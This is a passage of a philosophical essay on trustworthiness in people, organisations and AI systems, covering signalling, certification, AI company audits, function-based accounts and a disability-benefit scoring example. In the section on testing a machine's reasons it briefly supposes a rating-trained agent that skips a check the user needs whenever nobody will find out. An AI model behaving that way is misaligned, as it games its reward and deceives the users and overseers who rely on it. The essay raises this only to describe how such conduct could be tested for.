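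Clark explains how an organisation can have reasons of its own. On this account, people form an organisation when they offer one another their reliability in following a "decision-making structure", the roles and procedures that settle what each person should do towards a shared goal. In one example, Alan, Barbara and Catherine sell art at a craft fair. Alan notes the subject of every picture he sells, and Barbara totals the sales for each subject at the end of the month. Together they find out which subject sells worst, something neither would have found out alone. But if nobody raises it at a meeting, the business has the information and hasn't considered it.

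An organisation can pay attention to who depends on it in the same way. A hospital's board could require managers to find out who uses a clinic before closing it, and to explain in writing how what they found affected their decision. That would be close to what Jones means by taking something as a reason, because the patients' reliance would have a justifying role in the hospital's deliberations. Clark adds that an organisation must be able to control what its members do, if necessary through pay and the threat of dismissal. With enough control, the members needn't be trustworthy themselves.

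That is probably true of ringing patients about late results. But procedures can't cover every situation, just as the babysitter's instructions didn't cover the parents failing to come home. If a patient's phone is dead, the clerk can record that he rang and go home, or he can try her daughter. So an organisation needs rules that give weight to people's reliance, and some staff who would consider that reliance even without the rules.

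Clark's main example of failure is London's Metropolitan Police, as Baroness Casey described it in her 2023 review. The force publicised a strategy against violence towards women and girls but didn't fund it properly, and its domestic abuse investigators had "unmanageable caseloads". This is Ines's mistake with the contracts on a much larger scale. Senior decision-makers also ignored what the officers closest to the public told them, and the force treated holding a community meeting as equivalent to acting on what people said there, so it was badly placed even to find out what Londoners were counting on it for. Clark also suspects that officers trusted one another too much, which would help explain why the force sometimes believed them over their accusers. The share of Londoners who trusted the force fell from 89% in 2016 to 66% in 2022.

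### Penalties and profit

A sceptic might say that the hospital chases late results only because a patient once sued. Companies seem especially open to this suspicion. A company may track what people expect from it only because their expectations affect its profits, just as the merchant Trifonov repaid his loans only while he could hope for new ones.

Clark also discusses the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with computers that switched on emission-reducing technology during official tests and left it off on the road, where emissions were up to 40 times higher than the company claimed. Jones tests whether someone is acting only from fear by imagining that nobody can punish her on this one occasion. Volkswagen more or less created that situation on the road, where its cars weren't being officially tested, and it failed Jones's test by leaving the technology off.

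Clark accepts that a business has to make money to survive, and that this can distort its decisions. Managers may rely on financial reasons out of habit, a company near bankruptcy may ignore everything but money, and owners may make profit the only aim. But Clark thinks nothing about business itself makes this inevitable. The remedy is to write commitments into a company's constitution, so that later managers and investors can't easily drop them.

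The news agency Reuters tried this. When it needed money in 1941, its owners required anyone who bought shares to accept principles protecting its independence and freedom from bias. When Reuters went public in 1984, a separate company gained the power to stop any shareholder from controlling more than 15% of Reuters. But when Reuters came under financial pressure again and merged with the Thomson Corporation, the separate company's trustees waived the limit despite opposition from staff unions. The merged company adopted revised principles and later sold most of its financial data business. Under its new owners, that business dropped some Reuters stories from its terminals, including coverage of the Tiananmen Square anniversary.

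Clark doesn't claim to know whether the principles worked. Their history suggests that investors will accept aims other than profit, but that such protections are weakest when money is short, which may be when the people relying on the company most need them. Clark thinks, as few boards probably would, that a company that can survive only by letting down those who trust it should sometimes close, much as a scout leader who can't keep an expedition safe should take everyone back to the bus.

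Still, wanting a profit doesn't make a company untrustworthy, any more than wanting to be paid makes a dentist untrustworthy. The sceptic is right about companies that would disregard their customers entirely if they could do so without harming themselves. Whether a particular company is like that depends on its procedures and people, which outsiders usually can't see.

### Too many people to know

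Alfano and Huijts call their measure of how someone is disposed towards people in general "global rich trustworthiness". It matters more for a hospital than for a translator. Ines can show Paul a sample of her work in person, whereas a hospital has to show its trustworthiness to thousands of people who will never meet its managers.

In a village, people learn whom to trust largely through gossip. Alfano and Huijts cite an estimate that people spend at least 60% of their conversation on relationships and personal experiences. They also cite research on computer networks in which a message reached almost everyone even when each member passed it on only 60% to 80% of the time. Villagers can even learn from hearing nothing, because if the baker had cheated anybody, they would have heard. But a hospital's patients mostly don't know one another, and hardly any of them know the person who looks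 after its records. They also can't get to know the hospital by laughing and crying with it, as friends do with each other. The hospital will have a reputation, but people it has neglected may reasonably ignore its assurances that it has changed.

Someone the patients already trust can vouch for the hospital. When trust passes along a chain like this, Alfano and Huijts require every link to concern the same thing. If your family doctor tells you that the hospital will look after your records, you have to trust her about records and trust her judgement of who else is good with them, not just trust her about your blood pressure. If you later get to know the hospital and stop trusting it, you may start to doubt her too.

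In a survey that Alfano and Huijts cite, people considered a hypothetical project to store carbon dioxide underground. Their trust in the government predicted whether they trusted the whole group running the project much better than their trust in industry did. A distrusted company may therefore gain from a more trusted partner, though only where people trust the government.

It can also be unclear who is speaking for an organisation. Clark describes a meeting towards the end of the Second World War at which President Roosevelt assured King Ibn Saud that he would consult both Arabs and Jews before adopting a policy on Palestine. Roosevelt meant this as a personal commitment, but the king took it as the American government's. President Truman abandoned the commitment within months. Clark thinks the king's interpretation was reasonable, so the government had signalled something it wasn't going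 to do.

Companies can't solve the problem by declaring their good intentions. In one study that Alfano and Huijts describe, people trusted companies less when they defended carbon storage with environmental arguments, because these didn't match the motives people already attributed to them. Alfano and Huijts recommend three less direct policies:

- *Voice* means giving those whom a decision affects a real part in making it. This also shortens the chain of people through whom news of their needs has to travel.
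- *Response* means providing honest information in good time, about what people are worried about and not just what the organisation wants to tell them.
- *Diversity* means having different sorts of people in senior posts, so that more of the public can find someone there who understands their situation.

Some evidence supports the first of these. In experiments on carbon storage, people trusted the decision-makers more if both industry and environmental groups had a say, and more still if the public did too. Hearing from only one group didn't help, even if it was a group people trusted.

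But an untrustworthy organisation can hold a consultation too. Some people living near a new power line in the Netherlands thought that officials had listened to them only to avoid unrest. Alfano and Huijts call this "window dressing" and think people are right to distrust organisations that do it. Before the decision, though, the residents may have had no way to tell a sincere consultation from a sham one.

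### Identical signals

When a trustworthy institution and an untrustworthy one send the public the same message, the message can't help anyone choose between them. Goodman and Milne (2024) call this the trustworthiness recognition problem in *Signalling and rich trustworthiness in data-driven healthcare*.

Goodman and Milne compare this to the Contract Game, which economists and biologists use to study exchanges. Principals control something valuable, and agents perform a service to get it. A principal wants the best service while giving up as little as possible, and an agent wants to get as much as possible for the least effort. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, the principals deal only with good agents and set up barriers that keep out the rest. If they can't tell good agents from bad, they waste their resources, and eventually the exchange breaks down.

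England's failed care.data scheme of 2014, which would have gathered patients' GP records into a central database, fits this model fairly well. The patients were the principals, and the bodies that wanted their records were the agents. Goodman and Milne report that critics identified a lack of trust as a core failing of the scheme. In the model, patients can lack the trust they need to agree even if most people think the health service is probably honest. Suppose a patient thinks careful use of her records would do some good and careless use would do nine times as much harm. She should agree only if she is more than 90% confident that the people using them will be careful. A promise of confidentiality won't raise her confidence if a careless body would have made the same promise.

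Costly signalling, an idea from biology, is a possible solution. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals can believe a signal if sending it burdens the sender, and Alan Grafen later showed mathematically how this could work. For example, bringing back meat is better evidence of hunting skill than boasting, because an unskilled hunter can boast as well as a skilled one but can't bring back as much meat.

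Expense alone doesn't make a signal reliable, however, because a rich, careless company can afford a better advertising campaign than a poor, careful one. The signal has to cost the untrustworthy more than it costs the trustworthy, and the value of being trusted has to fall between the two costs. Suppose a good hygiene rating brings a restaurant £10,000 a year. If earning it would cost a clean restaurant £3,000 and a filthy one £15,000, only the clean restaurant will try to earn it.

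For health data, Goodman and Milne suggest being open about the drawbacks of sharing and about deals with industry, in a form that lets the public hold organisations to account. This is roughly the right kind of signal, because publishing every deal does much more harm to an organisation with embarrassing deals than to one without them. But Goodman and Milne offer only a theory, so we can't conclude that openness would have saved care.data, since some patients may have understood the scheme and objected to it.

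### Who certifies the certifier?

The Food Standards Agency rates restaurant kitchens in the United Kingdom on a scale from 0 to 5, and many restaurants put the result in the window. Goodman and Milne observe that customers then place their trust mainly in the agency and less in the restaurant.

So certification does move the problem, but often to a place where it is easier to deal with. Diners can learn about one agency more easily than about every restaurant in a strange town, and the agency doesn't make money from selling meals. If a restaurant could choose and pay its own inspector, this advantage would shrink, because inspectors who gave low scores might lose business. The diner would then have to ask who checks the inspectors, and could ask the same about whoever checks them. This chain of checks has to end somewhere, preferably with a body that would lose more than it gained by issuing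 a false certificate.

A certificate also covers only what the inspectors looked at. Goodman and Milne point out that a clean kitchen can serve bad food. They add that the agency's policy of publishing its papers may have encouraged staff to discuss things informally instead of writing them down. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn an organisation's reasons from its records, since people write differently when they expect an audience.

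Clark is stricter and doesn't count outside regulation as contributing to trustworthiness unless the organisation makes the regulator's standards its own. Jones would presumably agree that a restaurant isn't trustworthy to its customers about hygiene if it cleans only for inspections. A certificate can still be very useful to them, because it lets them rely on a restaurant they have no reason to trust.

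### Trustworthy to some people and not to others

On Jones's account, trustworthiness is always towards someone, whereas a rating in a window is the same for everyone who sees it. This matters most for organisations that have to serve a whole population. Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, discuss national identification systems, which hold records on a country's people and let them prove who they are. The users of such a system have conflicting interests, so it is hard to see how it could be equally trustworthy to all of them.

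Suppose banks can use one of these systems to confirm a customer's identity in seconds, and the immigration police can search the same records. Banks and most citizens can rely on the system, but a woman whose visa has expired can't rely on it to keep her address private, however competently its staff run it.

Smart and colleagues think the system could still be trustworthy without qualification. They take trustworthiness to mean keeping people's expectations accurate, either by doing what they expect or by telling them not to expect it. A soldier who won't defect can still be trustworthy to the enemy, provided he never led them to think he would. The operators of an identification system should therefore be honest about what it does and bind it to published commitments.

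This is good advice, and close to what Jones expects of richly trustworthy people. But the account seems to include the flatmate who truthfully tells everyone never to rely on him, whom Jones excludes. Honest warnings also help only people who can go elsewhere. In an example from Smart and colleagues, a man asks his wife to fly a plane, which she can't do, and she remains trustworthy by refusing. He can find another pilot, but someone who needs an identity card to collect her pension has to use the system even if its operators have warned her about it.

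### AI companies and their auditors

Companies that develop artificial intelligence have to convince customers, regulators, competitors and their own staff that their work is good for society. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, studies the signals they use to do this. These include published ethical principles, scores on fairness tests and anything else outsiders can see, including what a company leaves out. A company that advertises a good score on one test but omits a poor score on a related one misleads people without saying anything false.

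Some of these signals are much easier to fake than others. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, whereas a harmless frog can have the bright colours of a poisonous one. Ethical principles, like the frog's colours, are relatively easy to fake. Rosenstock notes that the people who write them may be entirely sincere, but we can learn little from their sincerity about what the company will do.

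Signals also stop being informative once people are rewarded for producing them. Rosenstock gives the example of the British colonial government, which offered a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. If customers choose AI products by their scores on a fairness test, companies have a reason to raise the scores by whatever method is cheapest.

Rosenstock prefers Jones's definition to Hardin's as a guide to what to look for, because nobody can directly observe a company's motives. Rosenstock derives three things from it that might be visible: whether the company is competent, whether it knows that people are relying on it, and whether that knowledge affects its decisions. The last is the hardest to detect, and it isn't clear that Jones's definition works better than Hardin's here, because outsiders can often work out how a company makes its money more easily than they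 can discover which reasons its managers found compelling.

Rosenstock's practical advice wouldn't necessarily produce companies that are trustworthy in Jones's sense either. Rosenstock considers three ways to deal with students who get a chatbot to write their essays. A teacher can police them, set assignments they can't do well without learning something, or help them to want to learn. Rosenstock thinks the second approach is best for companies, with demands designed so that behaving well is also the rational response to incentives. That might make companies safer, which may be all that most people want from them. But it would give them the kind of reason Trifonov had, and they might stop behaving well if the incentives changed.

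Rosenstock is warier of policing, which includes audits, because companies will look for loopholes. The US government and the largest AI companies have nevertheless recently agreed on audits. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then, each is also to announce a timetable for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

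The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the underlying accord "nonbinding".

These pledges have the weakness as signals that Goodman and Milne describe. All six companies made the same promises with the same dates, so the promises can't help anyone tell a careful company from a careless one. Hiring an auditor probably costs both kinds about the same, but giving the auditor full access and letting it publish whatever it finds would do far more harm to a careless company. A company that volunteered to do this would therefore give outsiders some evidence that it is careful.

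The companies are also to hire the auditors themselves, which could compromise the auditors' independence. A government body could check the auditors, but it would need to be independent too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, a division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about the centre's independence. If the centre vouched for an auditor, that might not reassure people who distrust the White House.

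An auditor with enough access could still learn things that no test score would show. Suppose its staff read the minutes of a meeting where managers postponed withdrawing an old product, at some expense, because hospitals still relied on it. The minutes would be evidence of the last item on Rosenstock's list, that people's reliance had affected a decision. They would be better evidence if the meeting took place before the company knew an auditor would read them.

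## Whether a machine can be trustworthy in this sense

An auditor might find evidence that an AI company takes people's reliance seriously, but most users of its chatbot never deal with the company. They ask the chatbot about a rash or a tenancy agreement and plan around its answer, so we might ask whether the chatbot itself could be trustworthy.

It is easy to grant that a machine can meet the competence requirement in Jones's definition. Some systems already diagnose certain cancers much better than human doctors, as Kelp and Simion point out in *Trustworthy AI* (2024), and the definition doesn't require competence to be human.

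The definition also requires B to take A's counting on her as a compelling reason to act as counted on. A machine can meet this condition only if someone's reliance affects what it does by helping to justify one action over another. A satnav doesn't meet it, because it works out the same route whether the driver is late for a funeral or out to look at the leaves.

Language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks, seem to come closer to being trustworthy in this sense. Suppose Owen asks one to book him a train to a job interview and mentions that he won't get another chance. The agent writes that he must not be late, rejects the cheapest train because it leaves him only eight minutes to spare, and books the train before it. If the trip had been a day out, it would have booked the cheapest. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves like this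 has treated Owen's reliance on it as a reason for its choice.

### Reliable but not trustworthy

One argument against trustworthy machines starts from Jones's view of what the concept of trustworthiness is for. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), Pepijn Al takes from Jones and Thomas Simpson the idea that trust and trustworthiness make it less risky for people to depend on one another. When you trust a friend with a secret, you signal that you are counting on him, and if he is trustworthy this gives him an extra reason to keep it. But trusting your car doesn't make it less likely to break down. Al's summary, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, gives the example of YouTube's recommendations, which don't get better because you trust them. Al concludes that we only rely on such systems, and should direct our trust to the people who develop and use them.

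One objection is that many people say they trust their satnavs, and some sincerely feel that they do. Al replies that the function of trust gives us a reason to judge these attitudes by the standard of trust between people. A harder objection is that we also trust animals and institutions. Al answers that both can respond to us. A trustworthy dog responds to its owner's trust, unlike a parrot that talks on command, and a hospital can't be trustworthy if its staff are indifferent to patients' trust, even if their care is perfect.

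Both comparisons make it harder to exclude machines. Jones groups dogs with rivers and markets, as things that can't respond to being counted on in the way a friend can. If we relax that standard enough to admit a good dog, it is less obvious that we can exclude Owen's agent. The clerk who rings patients about late results only because it is his job suggests that a hospital can respond to its patients partly through a procedure, and it is hard to see why that would change if a computer followed the procedure. Al could say that the people who set up the procedure are the ones who responded to the patients. That seems right, but people who write a program could be responding in the same way.

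Al's conclusion is also limited to *narrow* AI, meaning systems built for a particular kind of task, such as recommending videos. The argument depends on the premise that trusting a machine makes no difference to what it does, which can't be taken for granted with language models. Whatever a user writes becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so telling it that you are counting on the answer can change the answer.

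A change in behaviour isn't enough for trustworthiness. A lift door reopens when someone steps into the beam, but nobody thinks it treats her presence as a reason to reopen. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a common sceptical view that current systems act in accordance with reasons but can't act *for* them. The paper's own view is that a language model produces statements for people to assess but doesn't take part in assessing them, so nobody can hold it to account as they would another speaker. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, accepts that chatbots adapt to what users write but denies that they do so by reflecting on the norms they act on and changing direction as a result.

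*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an artificial agent that bases its moral decisions on normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action. The paper grants that machines lack motives in the human sense, but proposes that such an agent can still be morally trustworthy if it is reliably competent and consistently willing. The agent counts as willing if it consistently acts "in accordance with its normative reasons". A sceptic will object that merely acting in accordance with reasons is not enough for trustworthiness.

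### Testing a machine's reasons

For Jones, taking a consideration as a reason requires it to play a justifying role in deliberation, but no particular feeling or motive has to lie behind it. So it may be possible to test a machine for something similar.

We could repeat Owen's request but add that his sister is driving him to the interview, so the ticket is only a backup. If the agent takes just as much trouble as before, it was probably responding to the word "interview" and not to his dependence on the train. We could also give the agent something to gain by letting him down. Companies train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, so a model might learn to attend to users' reliance only when this affects the rating. If the agent skips a tedious check that Owen needs whenever nobody will find out, his reliance matters to it only as the colonel's expectations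 mattered to Trifonov.

The agent's written account of its reasons is weaker evidence. It wrote that Owen had to be on time, but that sentence may have had no influence on which train it booked. One could test this by deleting or altering the sentence and seeing whether the booking changes. People also give reasons that had little to do with what they did, but we can't run this test on them.

An agent that passed all these tests would do much of what Jones wants from trustworthy people. It wouldn't matter that it became this way through training, because adults also train children to care that others are counting on them. Some people would still say that the agent was only imitating a conscientious assistant. They may be right, but they would need to explain what taking someone's reliance as a reason involves beyond giving it the right role in deliberation, which Jones's definition doesn't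 cover.

Jones's definition of trustworthiness requires responsiveness because she thinks that is what the concept is meant to pick out. Some philosophers think this requirement is unfair to machines. They argue that it is there only because competent people sometimes don't bother to use their competence, and that since machines can't be lazy, competence that holds up when conditions change should be enough for them. That might be true of a scanner, but an agent can work more or less thoroughly and may stop before it has finished, so it can be competent and still let people down.

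Other objections depend on her earlier work. *Limits of trust in medical AI* quotes her 1996 account of trust and observes that AI systems, unlike human clinicians, have no goodwill towards us and no motivation to act in our interests. That is a reason not to trust them in the 1996 sense, but it doesn't settle whether they could meet Jones's 2012 definition, which no longer requires goodwill.

The strongest remaining reason for doubt is responsibility. Al points out that it makes no sense to blame Google Maps for betraying you, and that blaming it won't affect your next route. A chatbot will apologise if you tell it that it has let you down, and may do better for the rest of the conversation, but it may well make the same mistake with the next user unless the company changes it. Jones wants a concept of trustworthiness partly so that we can encourage people to be trustworthy. You can do that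 by complaining to a friend who lets you down, but a complaint about a chatbot usually has to reach the company before it can do anyone else much good.

In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) draw a similar line for honesty. They define an honest act as one that gives someone reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together, and they think the notion applies only to systems we can aptly treat as persons. But part of their account of honest speech could guide the design of a chatbot whether or not it is a person. They hold that you can't honestly assert something if you have reason to think the listener wouldn't rely on it, given what he has at stake and how good your evidence is. So a guess about the dose of a medicine might be fine in a pub quiz, but not for a parent about to give the medicine to a child. A chatbot that distinguished the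 two cases would be adjusting its answer to the listener's reliance, which is much of what Jones asks for.

We can also ask more of a machine than reliability without asking for trustworthiness. In *Credible LLMs*, Jörg Löschke proposes judging language models by their credibility. Advice is supposed to give us a reason to believe or do something, so an adviser has to meet a higher standard than something we merely rely on.

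### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp avoid most of these difficulties by defining trustworthiness in terms of obligations rather than psychology. They therefore need only show that machines have obligations, and they argue that functions create them. A heart, for example, ought to beat at a certain rate because its function is to pump blood, even though it has no mind.

Machines can have two sorts of function. A machine's design function is whatever its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function is whatever useful thing earlier machines of its type did that helps to explain why people still make them. The two usually coincide. A knife's designer meant it to cut, and people still make knives because earlier knives cut things for them.

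Simion and Kelp's main example is a system for diagnosing cancer whose design leaves it unable to recognise simple, common tumours. It meets its design norms because it does everything in its specification. But hospitals have such systems because earlier ones found tumours, so finding tumours is the etiological function of the type. A system of that type ought to work in a way that reliably finds tumours in normal conditions, and this one doesn't. Simion and Kelp hold that etiological norms override design norms when the two conflict, because the most important thing about something with a function is that it reliably fulfils that function. So the system is less trustworthy than an ordinary one that finds simple tumours, even though both work as designed.

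Accounts based on commitments can give the wrong answer about whether a machine is trustworthy. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes an AI system's trustworthiness as its capability to uphold "predefined commitments" that ensure it functions correctly. This works well if doctors or regulators define the commitments, but a manufacturer that defines them can make a poor product count as trustworthy by committing it to very little.

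Simion and Kelp can also explain why different types of machine need different qualities to be trustworthy. A system that scores people's creditworthiness ought to be explainable, because someone refused a mortgage needs to know what to change. They think a diagnostic system needn't explain much to patients, who wouldn't understand the explanation.

Dong-yong Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations at all. Choi imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being and shapes her mind so that she will devote her life to navigating vehicles. Her skill at navigating has also kept her alive. She seems to have both sorts of function, but she has no obligation to navigate for anyone, so it is unclear why the same facts would oblige a satnav.

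Kelp and Simion reply that things with functions aren't obliged to fulfil them in all circumstances. A satnav that nobody installs hasn't failed its obligations, because it ought to guide drivers only when it is functioning normally in normal conditions. This is true of satnavs but doesn't answer Choi, because the woman could be wide awake in a moving car with a map on her knees and still have no obligation to navigate. A better reply might be that, unlike a satnav, she can reject the purpose someone made her for. A satnav's function simply gives us a standard for telling good satnavs from bad ones.

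But if that is all the function does, a machine's obligations are much more limited than a person's. A patient whose tumour goes undetected can complain that the hospital owed her a proper diagnosis, but it would be strange for her to say that the scanner owed her one.

Choi also argues that trustworthiness can go beyond obligation. Suppose two devices are equally disposed to navigate, but only one has an obligation to. Choi thinks the other is at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, since it does what it doesn't have to do. Kelp and Simion answer that most philosophers who write about acts beyond the call of duty think there is some obligation to perform them. They add that extras often have nothing to do with trustworthiness. If two nurseries have identical records but one gives the children a sticker every week, you might reasonably prefer it, but it isn't more trustworthy. They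 are right about the stickers, but Choi's device without the obligation does the whole job that people use the other one for, rather than adding an extra.

J. Adam Carter raises a different problem, which Kelp and Simion set out as a dilemma. The cancer system's function is to represent something accurately. If only functions like this create the relevant obligations, the account can't be used to judge whether a program for writing useful code is trustworthy. If other functions count as well, YouTube's recommender may be maximally trustworthy even if it promotes conspiracy theories, because it could still perfectly fulfil its function of keeping people watching.

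Kelp and Simion accept the second option. They say the recommender can be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching without being trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, though what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms still affect whether and how we should use the recommender, but not how trustworthy it is.

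The comparison suggests that an account based on function leaves out who is relying on the system. The gang member is trustworthy *to his boss*, and the recommender is at best trustworthy to YouTube. Viewers want something good to watch, and perhaps to get to bed on time, but they aren't counting on the recommender to keep them watching. Jones's definition specifies who is counting on the trusted party, so it can separate the company from the viewers. A function that persists because it makes the company money may involve no obligation to viewers. The cancer example hides this problem because the patient, the doctor and the hospital all want the system to find the tumour.

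The functions of a general-purpose chatbot are harder still to identify, since people use it for computer code, homework and company. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues make a related point that it is unclear which norms of honesty apply to AI systems, because the social role of these systems is underspecified. Most people know roughly what they can count on a pharmacist for, but they have no such settled understanding of chatbots.

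Kelp and Simion also dispute the common view that machines can't betray us. They distinguish predicting that something will happen from expecting it in the sense that it *ought* to happen. Betrayal, they suggest, involves disappointing the second kind of expectation, which we can have of anything with a function. But a kettle has a function, and few people feel betrayed when it fails to boil water. Their more practical argument is that patients may refuse to rely on diagnostic systems they don't trust, and will suffer for it, so we need an account on which trusting these systems can be rational. That is a real worry, but showing patients how often a system is right might reassure them without anyone having to call it trustworthy.

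### The machine as part of an institution

Fei Song, another of Kelp and Simion's critics, suggests that we can trust the whole network a machine belongs to if the people in it have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even if every part of it meets this standard. This is a good objection, and a reason to look also at how the parts fit together.

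In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, Duncan Purves, Schuyler Sturm and John Madock (2024) treat an AI system as a complex system spread through a larger institution. They think existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full agents, which makes talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, or reduce it to reliability. To avoid both, they consider only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for beneficial or harmful treatment, which would include systems for loans and parole. They hold that such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally salient facts about the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both.

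Their account builds on Purves and Davis's *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, which adapts both of Jones's definitions to institutions. Purves and Davis replace the requirement that a person take another's reliance as a reason with the requirement that an institution be "non-accidentally responsive" to it. An institution meets this requirement if people have successfully designed its procedures and incentives so that its representatives will act as the public is counting on them to. Purves and Davis don't claim that institutions themselves take anything as a reason, and they are happy to call what they describe "quasi-trustworthiness" if someone insists that trustworthiness requires this.

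Purves, Sturm and Madock move further from Jones by requiring a response to morally salient facts. Suppose the law gives a benefit to anyone who can't walk fifty metres. How far an applicant can walk is clearly a salient fact, and a system might respond to it perfectly without considering that she needs the money by Friday. Her reliance could also count as a salient fact, but Jones makes reliance central, while for Purves and colleagues it would be one fact among several. Their version may suit a public agency better in this respect, because an applicant can rely on a payment she isn't entitled to.

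The requirement of evidence corresponds to rich trustworthiness, which Jones separates from basic trustworthiness. On their account, unlike hers, a secret system isn't trustworthy in any sense, however good it is. The evidence they require is also public, whereas Jones asks B to signal reliably *to A*. An applicant may learn nothing from a technical report published on a website. Purves and Davis are closer to Jones here, since they require the institution to give the person who depends on it adequate reason to believe in it.

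The case of Eric Loomis shows why evidence matters. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a program that rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the program's method was a trade secret, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. Purves and Davis also describe a prisoner in New York who lost his chance of parole after someone entered wrong information about him into a similar program. He knew about the error but couldn't examine the program to prove that the error had affected the result. Even if both programs were accurate on average, neither man had much reason to believe that his own case had received proper attention.

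### A claim for disability benefit

All these questions arise when a public agency uses a model to help decide benefit claims. In an invented example, Nadia has an illness that lets her walk a mile on some days and keeps her in bed on others. She applies for a disability benefit. A private vendor's model uses her form and medical records to produce a score for how likely she is to qualify. Greg, a caseworker, sees the score and makes the decision.

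| Party | Who counts on them, and for what | How they can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the applicant | The agency, for a full and honest account of her illness | She can explain that it varies, if the form has room for this |
| Greg, the caseworker | Nadia, to consider her claim properly; the agency, to catch the model's mistakes | He can ring her, ask her doctor for a letter or overrule the score, if he has time |
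| The agency | Nadia, for a correct and prompt decision and a fair appeal; Greg, for time and training | It can change the form, Greg's workload or the contract, or stop using the model |
| The vendor | The agency, for an accurate model and honesty about its weaknesses; Nadia, though she has never heard of it | It can test the model, correct it and let others examine it |
| The model | Greg and the agency, for a sound score | It can take account of whatever is in the record, but not of how badly she needs the money |

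Responsiveness can fail before the model has calculated anything. Nadia has to tick one of two boxes on the form to show whether she can walk two hundred metres. She ticks "yes" because on a good day she can. Her answer is honest, but it leaves out the most important fact about her illness, which is that it varies from day to day.

The model may then make things worse. If the vendor trained it on the agency's past decisions, and caseworkers used to be suspicious of illnesses that come and go, it will tend to give people with such illnesses low scores, even if nobody at the vendor bears them ill will. The score may also affect whether Greg believes what Nadia tells him later. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of NarxCare, whose algorithms estimate how likely American patients are to misuse painkillers. A high score can lead a doctor to distrust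 what a patient says about her own health.

Greg could still put things right. But suppose he has forty claims to decide by the end of the day and must write a page of explanation each time he overrules the model. He might treat Nadia's reliance as a reason, but not a compelling one. He may also be losing the skill he needs. Purves and Davis argue that algorithms in policing and the courts erode officials' expertise, because officials have to follow the results but cannot learn from them. They quote a police captain who, when asked how a crime-prediction program worked, said it involved "a mathematical equation I know nothing about".

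The agency may not notice any of this, because its overall results may improve. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims a year, 500 of them from people whose illnesses vary. Caseworkers on their own got 90% of both kinds right, or 9,000 claims in total. With the model, the agency gets 95% of the ordinary claims right but only 60% of the variable ones, or 9,325 in total. For people like Nadia, though, the number of correct decisions has fallen from 450 to 300. Since Jones defines trustworthiness towards a particular person, she can say that the agency has become more competent towards most applicants and less competent towards Nadia, a difference that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

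The vendor could correct the fault, but it hears only from the agency, and the agency thinks things are going well. A vendor paid for speed and overall accuracy has little reason to ask about a few hundred unusual claims. If the model is a trade secret, nobody else can easily find the fault.

Al would tell Nadia to trust the people who can respond to her trust. This is sensible, but each of them can respond to only part of what she is counting on. Greg can reconsider her claim but can't fix the model, and the vendor, who can fix it, doesn't know she exists. Both could be fairly conscientious and she could still lose her benefit. To know whether she can count on the decision, we have to look at how they pass on news of a problem to each other, and the main advantage of the institutional account is that it does this.

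The agency could improve matters without any change in Greg's character. It could add a question about bad days to the form and send all claims for variable illnesses to caseworkers, with enough time to consider them. At the old rate of accuracy, this would bring the number of correct decisions to 9,475. It could report errors found on appeal to the vendor and insist on a contract that requires the vendor to act on them. Purves and Davis suggest that regulators could require companies to waive their intellectual property rights when public institutions use their products, at least enough to let the people affected and oversight groups examine the products. The agency could also tell Nadia that it uses a model and what information the model had about her, so that she could see what was missing.

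A language-model agent might do better than the scoring model. It could read the letter Nadia attached to her form, notice that it doesn't match the box she ticked, and write to ask her about bad days. Greg doesn't have time to be that responsive, and someone who thinks such agents can treat a person's reliance as a reason to act might call this one trustworthy to her. But if the agency automatically closes any claim when the claimant hasn't replied within a week, and Nadia spends that week in hospital, she will still lose her benefit.

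## Whether machines can show where they are competent

Dora, the student translator, can do little for Paul, but he can rely on what she tells him about her limits. A language model could help him in the same way if it reliably marked which of its translations he could depend on. We can test this by comparing the confidence expressed in its answers with how often they are right. The test doesn't require us to decide whether the model treats Paul's reliance as a reason to act.

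### Calibration and abstention

A system can signal its competence by expressing more or less confidence in an answer, or by declining to answer. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Researchers call declining to answer *abstention*, which includes replies such as "I don't know".

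*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help Paul decide which answers to check. For that, the system also needs *discrimination*, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

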